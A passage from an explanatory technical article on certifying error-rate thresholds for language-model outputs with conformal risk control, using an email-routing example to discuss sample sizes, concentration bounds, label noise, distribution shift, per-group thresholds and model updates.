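The number of accepted emails needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the target. If the true risk at a threshold of 0.85 is 8%, an 80% chance of approval requires about 1,000 accepted emails. At 60% coverage, the company would have to run nearly 1,700 emails instead of 500. Whether this is worth it depends on how much the company saves by raising coverage from 44% to 60%.

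### The abstention floor

Some targets force a pipeline to turn away many cases however good the score is and however many labels there are. Let μ be the base error rate and a the share of cases turned away. Turning a case away removes at most one error, so accepted errors still make up at least μ − a of all cases. The target allows them to make up at most α(1 − a). Putting these together gives

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

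Suppose the small model would send 300 of 1,000 emails to the wrong department, and the target is an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. With a perfect score, the pipeline could accept all 700 correct answers and up to 77 wrong ones, for an error rate of 77/777, or 9.9%. It would have to escalate the other 223 emails, in line with the formula's 22.2%. If the 10% limit instead applies to accepted errors as a share of all emails, the minimum escalation rate is μ − α, or 20%.

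In a cascade, escalated cases can go to a better model, so the floor for the whole pipeline depends on the share of cases that every model gets wrong. If the large model is right on 200 of those 300 emails, the share that both models get wrong is only 10%, and the floor is zero.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends estimating μ before any calibration. With a 10% target, the floor on TriviaQA was 50% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 18.9% for the 72-billion-parameter version. On NQ Open, a harder set of questions, the larger model's floor was 66.7%. These are older models, and a newer one with a lower base error rate would have a lower floor.

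The share of cases turned away is usually far above the floor, because the score ranks some wrong answers above right ones. Losses that fall between 0 and 1 can widen the gap. Suppose losses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the target is an average of 0.25. The floor is one third, but the pipeline has to turn away half the cases even with a perfect score, because the half with the lowest losses already averages 0.25.

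### Three ways to compute the margin

Kotte also tested how often a target can be certified in practice, using six open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were extracting names from text, answering questions, taking multiple-choice tests, and filling in JSON records. With up to six confidence scores and four targets from 5% to 20%, this gave 716 combinations. Each combination used 60% of its dataset for calibration, with δ = 0.10.

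Kotte compared three tests. Two of them add a margin to the average loss L̂ over the n accepted cases:

- **Hoeffding:** L̂ + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )
- **Empirical Bernstein:** L̂ + √( 2σ² ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

Hoeffding's margin depends only on n, so it must be wide enough for losses that vary as much as possible. Bernstein's margin uses the observed variance σ². When nearly all losses are zero, its middle term almost vanishes, but the last term, which accounts for having estimated the variance, does not shrink with σ².

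The third test uses betting. A program starts with 1 unit of money and, before looking at each accepted case, stakes some of it on the loss being below the target. With a 10% target and the largest stake that Kotte allows, a right answer multiplies the money by 1.05 and a wrong one by 0.55. On average, the money stays level if 10% of answers are wrong (0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1) and shrinks if more are. If a threshold's risk is at or above the target, the program therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever turning 1 unit into 10, so reaching 10 is good evidence that the risk is below the target. The stake shrinks as errors accumulate. Kotte runs the test with the cases in 22 different orders and uses the worst final result, which makes the test more cautious.

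Working out how many error-free cases each of Kotte's tests needs shows how much they differ:

| Target | Exact binomial | Betting | Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 49 | 71 | 150 |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 141 | 600 |
| 1% | 230 | 463 | 701 | 14,979 |

### What 716 attempts certified

Hoeffding certified 51 combinations, Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Almost all of them were JSON extraction, where the average base error rate was 3.3%:

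| Task | Combinations | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 88 | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Names in text | 324 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Question answering | 160 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Multiple choice | 144 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

None of the certified thresholds exceeded its target on the test data. Over five random splits, one combination did.

Sample size explains some of these counts. The JSON dataset has 600 cases, of which 360 were available for calibration. Hoeffding requires 600 error-free cases for a 5% target, so it could not certify any JSON combination at 5%. At the same target, Bernstein certified 9 of 22 and betting certified 12.

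The failures on the other tasks were due partly to the abstention floor and partly to weak scores. Kotte attributes them to the floor, because the tasks' base error rates were far above the strict targets. But the floor is only the minimum a pipeline must turn away, and a threshold that turns away more can still be certified. The best general score, agreement among ten sampled answers, ranked a good output above a bad one 60% to 82% of the time on these tasks, and several other scores were close to guessing.

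The order of testing probably mattered too. Kotte starts with the strictest threshold that accepts at least 20 calibration cases and stops at the first failure. Even with a 20% target, the betting test needs 26 error-free cases to pass, Bernstein 36 and Hoeffding 38. If the first threshold accepts only 20 to 25 cases, all three tests fail and the procedure stops there, however accurate the model is. Starting at a looser threshold might have certified more.

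The ranking of the tests changes at looser targets. With a 30% target, Hoeffding certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. Thresholds near such a target let through many errors, so the losses vary a lot. Bernstein's variance term then does little to tighten its upper limit, and its fixed term still raises it. For example, one threshold for the smallest Qwen model on TriviaQA accepted 222 answers, 21.6% of them wrong. Hoeffding's upper limit is 29.8%, which passes, and Bernstein's is 31.6%, which fails. Hoeffding can beat Bernstein from a target of about 17% with 88 accepted cases, 23% with 600 and 32% with 5,000.

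For answers that are simply right or wrong, an operator can ignore this comparison and use the exact binomial limit, which in the TriviaQA example is just under 26%, well below both of the others. For partial losses, the Hoeffding–Bentkus test from learn-then-test certifies everything that the Hoeffding test certifies. It certified 94 of the 716 combinations in Kotte's data, more than any of the three main tests.

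### Calibrating on less data

Kotte repeated the experiment with different shares of each dataset for calibration. The table shows the percentage of the 716 combinations certified, averaged over three splits:

| Data used for calibration | Hoeffding | Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 8.0% |
| 40% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 11.4% |
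| 70% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.9% |

The choice of test matters most when data are scarce. With 10% of the data, JSON extraction has 60 calibration cases. A 10% target requires at least 49 cases with the betting test, 71 with Bernstein and 150 with Hoeffding, so only the betting test has enough. The betting test certified more with a quarter of the data than Hoeffding did with 70%.

The gains also level off. For betting, going from 40% to 70% of the data added only 1.4 percentage points, presumably because weak models, weak scores or an unlucky start to the sequence limited the remaining combinations.

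Very small calibration sets can still be better than none. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for stopping a reasoning model early, once it seems confident enough. The risk is an accepted-error rate per query, meaning the share of all questions on which the model stops with a wrong answer. They calibrated Qwen3-8B on 8, 16 or 40 maths problems and tested it on 800. The fewer calibration problems they used, the more a Hoeffding margin improved on plain tuning.

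But the margin rules out most useful targets, because a target below it cannot pass. At δ = 0.10, the margin is 38 percentage points with 8 problems, 27 with 16 and 17 with 40. With the exact binomial test, targets as low as 25%, 13% and 6% could pass at those sample sizes. Wang and colleagues also search over thresholds and stopping signals without correcting for the number of candidates, and they note that a stricter version would divide δ among the candidates.

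### Small models that always sound sure

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether stated confidence is good enough to certify a threshold. Eleven open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Each of the 22 model-task pairs had 200 calibration questions, and δ was 0.05.

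With a 20% target, only three pairs got a threshold:

| Model and task | Coverage | Error rate among accepted test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No pair got one at 10%.

The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every pair of model and dataset, even though accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Even the best models' confidence scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about 65% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B had a base error rate of 21.5% on TruthfulQA, so meeting a 20% target required turning away at least about 2% of the questions. Because its confidence score was so weak, it had to turn away 56%.

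Recalibrating a model's confidence scores does not bring an unreachable target within reach. Shen fitted a curve that turned stated confidence into realistic probabilities, and for Gemma3-1B on ARC this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 69 points to 3. But a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order, so a threshold can still accept only the same sets of answers, with the same error rates. Gemma3-1B answered only a quarter of the questions correctly, and no threshold was found for it.

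The strongest pair failed at 10% for a different reason. Qwen2.5-14B got only 8.2% of the ARC test questions wrong, so it could have met a 10% target by answering everything, but 200 calibration questions were too few to show this. Shen's test divides δ by the number of distinct confidence values, which averaged about 20. A threshold that accepts all 200 questions then passes only if there are at most 8 errors, and an error rate of 8.2% produces about 16. Testing a single threshold fixed in advance would allow 12 errors. Shen would have needed about 1,700 calibration questions for an 80% chance of passing that single test.

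Coarse confidence values also limit where a threshold can go. If 60% of answers have a confidence of 0.95, a pipeline has to accept all of them or none. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training a reasoning model to give less bunched confidence values can increase the number of its answers that are certified. The study tests all 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, each at level δ/101. With δ = 0.05 and a 10% error target, this raises the minimum number of accepted cases needed, if none are wrong, from 29 to 73. That is a modest increase for being able to use a list of thresholds that doesn't depend on the data.

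Using labels to train a better scorer can help more than adding them to the calibration set. Messoudi and Mansar tested small models that return a score instead of text, for tasks such as blocking harmful messages or discarding irrelevant documents. The risk was the share of harmful messages among those let through, or of relevant documents among those discarded. With 250 to 1,051 calibration cases per dataset, learn-then-test found a threshold for 10 of 47 pairs of model and dataset at a 5% target, and for 20 at 10%. For one open model of 0.8 billion parameters, it found a threshold at a 15% target on only one of six datasets before the model was trained on about 10,000 labelled examples, and on all six afterward.

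Combining existing scores helped much less in Kotte's experiments. A learned combination improved the ranking slightly on average, but everything it certified could also be certified with a single score.

### What wrong labels do

The calibration test only sees the labels, so its guarantee is about them. Suppose a share η of labels is flipped at random. If the true error rate among accepted answers is r, the measured rate is

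r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = r + η(1 − 2r)

If the model's true error rate r is 5% and the label error rate η is also 5%, the measured error rate is 9.5%. At a measured rate of 5%, 80 accepted cases with 4 errors would be enough to pass a 10% target, but at 9.5% it takes more than 6,000 cases. If η is 10% or more, even a model that never errs appears to miss the target, and adding more labels of the same quality doesn't help.

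This is why coverage fell but the true error rate stayed below the target when Badshah and colleagues flipped labels. Other experiments had the same result. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of the calibration labels cut the share of accepted answers from 84.9% to 8.5% and ended violations of the target. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, flipping 15% raised abstention from 25% to 77% and lowered the true risk from 5.4% to under 0.1%.

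Labelling mistakes that favour the model are more dangerous. Suppose the clerk who labels emails sees the model's suggested department first and accepts 40% of its errors as correct. A true error rate of 16.7% is then measured as 10% and can pass the test. A larger calibration set labelled in the same way would not correct the measured rate, but it would make the company more confident in it.

The company can put an upper limit on the rate of hidden errors with a small audit. If a careful second reader checks 100 randomly chosen accepted emails that the clerk labelled correct and finds no hidden errors, then hidden errors make up at most 2.3% of such emails at δ = 0.10. Adding this to the 10% from the original test limits the true error rate to 12.3%. This combined limit holds with probability at least 80%, because either test can fail. The audited emails must be a fresh sample, so that the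 threshold does not depend on them.

### What a calibration set must satisfy

The labels have to measure the quantity that the guarantee covers. A single annotator's choice is only a proxy for what most people would choose, and a stronger model's answer is only a proxy for the correct one. The labelled examples also have to be the kind of case that the guarantee covers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) limits the share of attacks that a filter misses, so n in its bound counts only malicious examples. If 1% of traffic is malicious, a random sample needs about 2,200 messages to contain 22 attacks.

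The operator has to fix the model, the prompt and the confidence score before using the calibration labels. Picking the best of ten prompts on those labels is another uncorrected search. The prompt-optimization method avoids this by using one dataset to write candidate prompts, a second to choose and certify one, and a third to measure the result. A score learned from several signals needs its own training data for the same reason. Shen points out that a strictly increasing rescaling of the score can use the calibration labels, because the same answers are accepted at every cut-off once the cut-off is rescaled too. This exception doesn't cover a step function fitted to the labels, which can merge different scores into one.

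The same applies to thresholds, so *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses its full-sample bounds as a diagnostic and takes its guarantee from a split sample. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, splitting the sample produced a certified rule in 12 of 20 random partitions.

Collecting more labels after a failed test and trying again is also reuse, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. The company can plan for this by dividing δ among a fixed number of attempts. It could also use the betting test on one preset threshold, taking the emails in the order they arrive. The 10% limit covers the chance of ever reaching 10 units, so the company can check after every label and stop as soon as the money reaches that amount.

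Finally, each model in a cascade needs enough accepted cases of its own. The company can use unlabelled emails to find out how many each model will accept. It should plan for the number of errors it expects, not for the minimum sample that would be enough if there were no errors. If three models split δ = 0.10 between them, and each has a 10% target and a true risk of around 5%, each model needs well over 130 accepted emails.

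## Does the bound survive a change in the mix of queries?

Suppose 90% of the company's emails are easy and 10% are hard, and the small model's threshold accepts half of each kind. Among the accepted emails, 2% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones go to the wrong department. Selective risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which meets the 10% target despite the many errors on hard emails.

Now suppose half of the emails are hard, while the model, the threshold and the error rate for each kind of email stay the same. Selective risk rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%. The threshold misses its target once hard emails make up more than about a fifth of the total. The guarantee does not cover this case, because the new emails are not exchangeable with the calibration emails.

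### When a shift does little harm

In this example, the confidence score doesn't separate hard emails from easy ones, so the pipeline accepts both equally often. A shift is much milder if only the frequency of each score changes and answers with a given score are right as often as before.

In the company's calibration data, at a threshold of 0.90, the small model accepted 120 emails scoring 0.95 or higher, with 4 errors, and 100 scoring between 0.90 and 0.95, with 9 errors. If all accepted emails came from the lower band, selective risk would rise from 5.9% to about 9%, still within the target. At a threshold of 0.85, it could rise to about 14%, because the model made 11 errors on the 80 emails scoring between 0.85 and 0.90.

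*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* shows the contrast with a single model, Qwen3-4B, answering multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The target error rate was 10%, and the threshold was set using only easy questions. When "hard" meant that Qwen itself had low confidence, no hard questions passed the threshold, so there were no errors on them. Some did pass when "hard" meant that a different model had low confidence, and 23.3% of those answers were wrong.

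By contrast, calibrating only on questions where Qwen had low confidence made the threshold too strict. It accepted no easy questions, although accepting all of them would have given an error rate of 0.8%.

A smaller change in the mix can also break the target. The paper calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix with 17% easy and 50% hard. The table shows how often the measured error rate exceeded 10% over 500 random splits:

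| Model | No shift | More questions hard for this model | More questions hard for another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

Even without a shift, the bound is violated more often than the 5% that δ allows, because the calibration searches 100 thresholds without correcting for multiple testing and noise in the test sets adds to the count of violations.

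### Why the cascade of judges passed its test

Jung and colleagues found that their cascade still worked when it judged chat models that were not in the calibration data. They divided the Chatbot Arena pairs into two sets with no chat model in common, then calibrated on one set and tested on the other. The cascade met each target from 70% to 90% agreement in at least 90.7% of 1,000 random splits. At the 85% target, it judged 55.4% of pairs, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment.

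This shift is mild because only the models writing the responses changed. The users' prompts, the human labels and the judges came from the same sources in both sets. Jung and colleagues also divided the data at random, so there is no reason to expect either set to have stronger chat models. A developer testing a new chatbot often faces a larger change, because the chatbot is better than those in the calibration set and its responses may be harder to tell apart. The success rates are also weak evidence, since average agreement was again surprisingly close to most of the targets.

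### Changes of length and dataset

In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang and colleagues tested their rules for stopping a reasoning model early. Calibrating on problems with short reasoning and testing on problems with long reasoning had little effect on the rule that stops when the model is confident. The mismatch hurt another rule more. That rule ends the attempt if confidence does not rise fast enough, and the required rise depends on the length of the reasoning.

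They also calibrated the thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, using AIME (competition maths) and GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions). Plain tuning exceeded its targets by a wide margin, but thresholds with a correction for sampling noise stayed within theirs.

The correction was not designed for a change of dataset, but a Hoeffding margin at δ = 0.10 leaves 15 percentage points of room with the 50 calibration problems used in the paper's main test. The confidence rule also limits only the share of all queries on which the model stops early with a wrong answer, and that share can stay low on a harder dataset if the model rarely stops early.

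*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports another mild case, in which thresholds for long factual answers were calibrated on one benchmark, LongFact, and tested on another, FactScore. Averaged across models, the risk stayed close to its targets, though the results were worse than on LongFact.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, found a larger failure. They calibrated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on DAPO, a set of maths problems, so that it would answer at most 6.5% of all queries wrongly. The model made so few errors on DAPO that conformal risk control accepted every complete answer, and the same rule did so on the harder Omni-MATH problems. There, the model answered 9.8% of queries wrongly with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and 12.8% with a limit of about 8,000.

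Calibrating on 300 Omni-MATH problems instead lowered these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%. It also lowered the share of problems with an accepted correct answer, from 25.3% to 17.8% in the first case and from 30.5% to 24.3% in the second.

### How far the error rate can rise

If the mix of queries changes and the threshold stays fixed, the accepted-error rate per query can rise by at most the **total variation distance** between the old and new query populations. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two populations. The bound applies because the accepted-error rate is the probability of one such event, that the model is wrong and its score clears the threshold.

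Chen and Li apply this to conformal risk control. Let P be the calibration population and Q the new one, each described by its scores and whether the answers are right. Averaged over calibration sets,

accepted-error rate under Q ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The argument for a fixed threshold holds for every threshold at once, so it extends to high-probability guarantees. If the rate under P is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, then the rate under Q is at most α + TV(P, Q) with probability at least 1 − δ.

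In the opening example, hard emails rise from 10% to 50% of the total, so the total variation distance between the two populations of emails is 40 percentage points. Scoring and checking both populations in the same way cannot increase this distance. The pipeline accepts half of all emails, so the accepted-error rate per query rises from 2.9% to 10.5%, an increase of 7.6 points. The bound allows an increase of 40 points because it has to cover the case in which the pipeline accepts every additional hard email and gets it wrong.

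The bound is more useful for small shifts. Suppose a new product generates 3% of the emails and the other 97% are like the calibration emails. The total variation distance is then at most 3 percentage points, and the company can measure the new product's share without labelling any emails.

Selective risk is more sensitive than the per-query error rate. Suppose the pipeline had 44% coverage and a selective risk of 10%, so accepted errors made up 4.4% of all emails. If it accepts every email about the new product and gets them all wrong, the per-query error rate rises to 7.3% and selective risk rises to 16%.

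In general, unlabelled data cannot put an upper limit on the distance. A change in the distribution of scores proves a shift, but two populations can have the same distribution of scores and very different error rates.

### A threshold for each group

An operator who knows which groups may become more common can calibrate a separate threshold for each one. If every group's selective risk is at most 10%, the overall risk is also at most 10% for any mix of groups, as with the models in a cascade. The guarantee still requires that the mix of queries within each group stay the same, and that the operator can tell which group a new query belongs to before knowing the right answer.

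Separate thresholds worked well in the experiment with more hard questions. When difficulty was defined by another model's confidence, the target was exceeded in 2% of splits for Qwen and Llama and 7% for Gemma.

The main drawback is that each group needs its own labels. To guarantee all the groups at once, the operator splits δ between them, as in a cascade. With a 10% target and δ = 0.10, a threshold with no errors among its accepted cases needs 29 such cases in each of two groups, or 44 in each of ten. The company's 500 calibration emails include only about 50 hard ones, and the pipeline accepts about 25 of these. A threshold that accepts half of the hard emails or fewer therefore can't pass for this group. If the company can recognise hard emails by their topic, it can label more of them directly. Otherwise it needs to label at least 580 random emails to get 29 accepted hard ones.

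*Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* uses a separate threshold for each group of queries to choose between a fast model and a slow one. Its loss is relative to the slow model, as in *PAC Reasoning*. The table compares one shared threshold with separate ones, using a score based on token probabilities. "Group excess" is the paper's measure of how far errors within groups exceeded the limit under the shared threshold. With separate thresholds, it was zero on all three benchmarks.

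| Benchmark and limit | Group excess, shared threshold | Tokens saved, shared threshold | Tokens saved, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 5% | 1.0 points | 56.9% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, 8% | 10.3 points | 27.7% | 10.9% |
| GPQA, 15% | 0.3 points | 8.7% | 13.8% |

Across three scores and three benchmarks, separate thresholds saved fewer tokens than a single threshold in six of nine cases and more in the other three. They can save more because an easy group no longer has to use a threshold strict enough for a hard one. The paper proves that the best grouping never reduces use of the fast model, but the proof ignores the effect of having fewer labels for each group. The most efficient grouping may also differ from the one the operator needs to protect.

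The guarantee holds for each group separately at δ = 0.05, so with the seven subjects in MATH-500, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 35%. The method also uses *PAC Reasoning*'s normal approximation, which becomes less reliable as the groups get smaller.

If there are no predefined groups, the method can cluster queries by uncertainty score. Clustering this way does not protect groups that the score fails to separate. Billing emails and legal complaints with the same score would fall into the same cluster, even if the model made far more mistakes on the complaints.

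Making the groups smaller does not lead to a guarantee for each individual query. The paper cites a proof that such a guarantee would require sending almost every query to the slow model. Without further assumptions, the calibration data cannot establish the error rate on a query outside them.

### Sharing data between groups

Small groups often have too few labels for a threshold of their own. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* arranges groups in a tree, for instance with all queries at the top, subjects below, and difficulty levels within each subject:

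1. Drop any group with fewer than 30 calibration cases.
2. Choose thresholds for the most specific groups first, testing each group at δ divided by the number of groups in the tree.
3. Calibrate each larger group only on the cases that its subgroups did not accept, because those are the cases it will receive in use.
4. Check a new query against its most specific group's threshold. If it does not pass, try the next larger group, and abstain if it fails at the top too.

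On ARC-Challenge, this cut coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The measured error rate never exceeded 10% in any of the 500 splits for either model, but it averaged about 2%, so the method left most of the error budget unused.

The proof does not fully protect small groups. When a query falls back on a larger group's threshold, the guarantee covers only the average risk across all accepted queries in that group. If legal complaints have too few labels and use the threshold for all emails, they can still have a 40% error rate, and the overall risk rises if they become more common. The uncorrected search over 100 thresholds also weakens the guarantee.

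Its default version has another gap because it reuses the same labels at each level of the tree. In the paper's estimates, the effect is usually small, but the largest on ARC-Challenge was 34 percentage points. Using separate labels for each level avoids the problem, but it reduced coverage by 0.6 to 5.5 points in the paper's tests.

Most of the protection came from accepting fewer answers. The paper compared the tree with a single threshold strict enough to match its coverage. With Qwen, the worst-affected difficulty group exceeded the target in 1.0% of splits under either method, with or without the shift. The ordinary single threshold accepted many more answers, and its worst group exceeded the target in 70% to 96% of splits, depending on the model and the mix.

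An operator can find such a single threshold with a variant of learn-then-test. For each candidate threshold, the operator runs the binomial test separately in each group and approves the threshold only if every group passes. The operator doesn't need to split δ among the groups, because a threshold that is bad for some group can be approved only if that group's test passes by luck, which has a probability of at most δ. Fixed sequence testing then works as before.

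With a 10% target and δ = 0.10, each group needs at least 22 accepted cases, however many groups there are. Ten groups therefore need at least 220, compared with 440 for ten separate thresholds. But one rare or hard group can prevent any threshold from passing, or force a very strict threshold on all the others.

### Reweighting for a known shift

An operator who knows the new mix in advance can reweight the calibration data to match it. To go from 10% hard emails to 50%, the company gives each hard calibration email a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each easy one a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. The weighted error rate among accepted emails then estimates selective risk under the new mix.

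Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because the 50 hard emails now count for half of the total. The 500 weighted emails carry about as much information as 180 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula that divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

The exact binomial test does not apply to weighted errors. The company can still use it by keeping all 50 hard emails and each easy one with probability 1/9, which leaves about 100 emails with the new mix. The pipeline would accept about 50 of them, and a threshold could pass only if at most one of those were an error. At the old threshold's selective risk of 21%, about 10 would be errors, so that threshold would almost certainly fail the test.

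Reweighting assumes that the error rate for each kind of email stays the same. It cannot help with kinds of email missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples to reweight. If the company has to estimate the weights, errors in the estimates also weaken the guarantee. Separate thresholds need more labels but do not require the company to know the new mix.

The experiments on hierarchical thresholds also tested reweighting. With Llama, a threshold calibrated on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, accepted 28.8% of ARC-Challenge questions. Reweighting with estimated weights raised this to 37.8%, but calibrating on 100 labelled ARC-Challenge questions gave 55.9%, and 500 gave 70.4%. Pooling those 500 with the MMLU-Pro data gave only 41.7%. The paper reports coverage for this comparison but not error rates.

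### Queries from an unknown source

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines separate thresholds with a fallback for unfamiliar queries. The method is for models that choose from a fixed list of options, as the company's model does when it picks a department. A small classifier turns several signals into a risk score, including the model's highest probability and the gap between that and the second-highest. Learn-then-test sets a threshold on this score for each known source of queries.

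The program chooses a threshold by comparing the model's internal representation of a new query with stored examples from each source. It assigns the query to the nearest source if the distance is within the range that covers 95% of that source's reference examples. Otherwise, it treats the query as unknown and applies the stricter of two thresholds, one calibrated on ordinary data and the other on two datasets that stand in for possible shifts.

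The guarantee covers only known sources. Saeed and colleagues note that no guarantee is possible for unseen shifts, so they measure how often the pipeline misses the target. One of their tests shows why a guarantee is impossible, because they removed the correct option from the list and made every answer wrong. A pipeline that accepted any answer in that test had a selective risk of 100%.

In 27 tests on shifted data with a 10% target and δ = 0.10, the combined risk score missed the target in 3 to 5 tests, depending on the setup. Using the model's highest probability as the score, with thresholds certified in the same way, missed it in 5 to 15. Choosing thresholds by distance made little difference, so most of the improvement came from the combined score.

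Three misses in 27 is about the miss rate δ would allow if the guarantee applied. But the result covers only the shifts Saeed and colleagues chose, and a company's next shift may be worse.

The company could instead escalate every unknown email until it has enough labels to calibrate a threshold for the new source. With the same distance rule, this would also escalate up to about 5% of emails from familiar sources, and it would still miss unfamiliar emails that look like familiar ones. Saeed and colleagues had this problem with knowledge questions that resembled the ordinary data but that the model answered confidently and wrongly.

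## What happens when prompts, models or traffic change after calibration?

The company's 500 calibration emails produced 500 pairs, each consisting of a score and a record of whether the answer was right. The guarantee covers new pairs from the same source. Each pair depends on the model, the prompt and the scoring method as well as the email. If the company rewords the prompt, swaps the examples in it or updates the model, new pairs come from a different source and the guarantee no longer covers them, even if the emails are like the old ones.

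Suppose an update raises every score by 0.10, up to a maximum of 1, and changes no answers. The threshold of 0.90 now accepts every email that used to score 0.80 or higher, so it is equivalent to the old threshold of 0.80, which learn-then-test rejected. In the calibration data, it accepts 360 emails instead of 220, with 36 errors instead of 13. Selective risk rises from 5.9% to 10.0%, although the model is as accurate as before.

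In this case the company would notice the change because coverage jumped from 44% to 72%. But an update can also make more answers wrong without changing the scores, and the company would not notice that without labels.

### Checking an update

Recalibrating takes little work for a task like sorting emails, because the correct department for each email doesn't depend on the model. The company can run the new system on its 500 stored emails, compare the answers with their existing labels, and repeat the tests. This works as long as the company did not use those labels to choose the new prompt and the stored emails still resemble current ones. If a person has to judge each answer individually, as with summaries, a new system needs new labels. Each recalibration also has its own chance δ of producing a bad threshold, so ten updates at δ = 0.10 could produce one bad threshold on average.

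The company can also compare the two versions on fresh, unlabeled emails. If the new version accepts a wrong answer that the old version also accepted, the error isn't new. The accepted-error rate per query can therefore rise by at most the share of emails on which the new version accepts an answer that the old one did not. If that share is 1%, the rate rises by at most 1 percentage point. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large increase. In the example above, the share is 28%, but the rate rises by only 4.6 points, from 2.6% to 7.2%.

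*RADE* (2026) proposes a similar statistic, the share of requests whose outcome (answer, abstain or escalate) changes between versions. *RADE* notes that this misses requests where both versions answer but their answers differ, so the company should compare the answers too.

### Measured effects of prompt and model changes

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* includes a direct test of a prompt change. The researchers calibrated a threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions with a 10% target, then kept it while they changed the prompt:

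| Prompt | Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Calibrated for this prompt | 86.9% | 7.3% |
| Formal wording | Unchanged | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Unchanged | 67.4% | 20.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Recalibrated | 36.0% | 6.7% |

The formal wording did little harm, but the reasoning prompt lowered coverage and raised the error rate to twice the target. The paper attributes this to the model spreading its probability over more options under this prompt. That accounts for the lower coverage but not for the extra errors. Either the score became a worse guide to which answers were right, or the answers got worse. An operator who watched only coverage would have thought the pipeline had become more cautious. The test used only one small model and one dataset.

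The same researchers also compressed their models. Storing Gemma-3-4B's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered its accuracy from 77.7% to 74.1%, while coverage after recalibration fell from 29.4% to 5.8%, which shows how sensitive scores can be to compression. Because the researchers recalibrated each time, the results don't show how well a fixed threshold would have worked.

No one seems to have published a test that certifies a threshold on one model version and then applies it unchanged to the next. The closest evidence is *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), which compares only the scores that models gave the same 24 research papers. With a prompt to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30%, Claude Opus 4.6 gave those ratings to 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 to 12%. A fixed cut-off of 3 would therefore pass nearly every paper with one version and very few with the other. Changing the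 prompt or the client software moved a given model's share of 3s and 4s by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions ranged from 43 to 79 points. The comparison does not show which version was right more often.

It is hard to tell which cases a model update has made worse, which makes it hard to escalate only those cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates of open models and found no signal that worked for all five, including the new model's own confidence.

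A provider may also change a model without announcing it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and describes this as a possible sign of a silent change. A single failure could equally come from randomness in the model's output. Rerunning the stored emails on a schedule would give the company better evidence.

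### Moving the threshold after every case

**Adaptive conformal inference** (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold during use. For a pipeline that accepts scores at or above λ, the update after case t is

λₜ = λₜ₋₁ + γ(errₜ − α)

Here errₜ is 1 if the pipeline accepted a wrong answer and 0 if it accepted a right one or escalated. The step size γ controls how fast the threshold moves. With α = 5% and γ = 0.01, each accepted wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.0095, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the pipeline accepts a wrong answer for one email in 20.

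Adding up the updates over T emails gives

accepted-error rate per query = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (γT)

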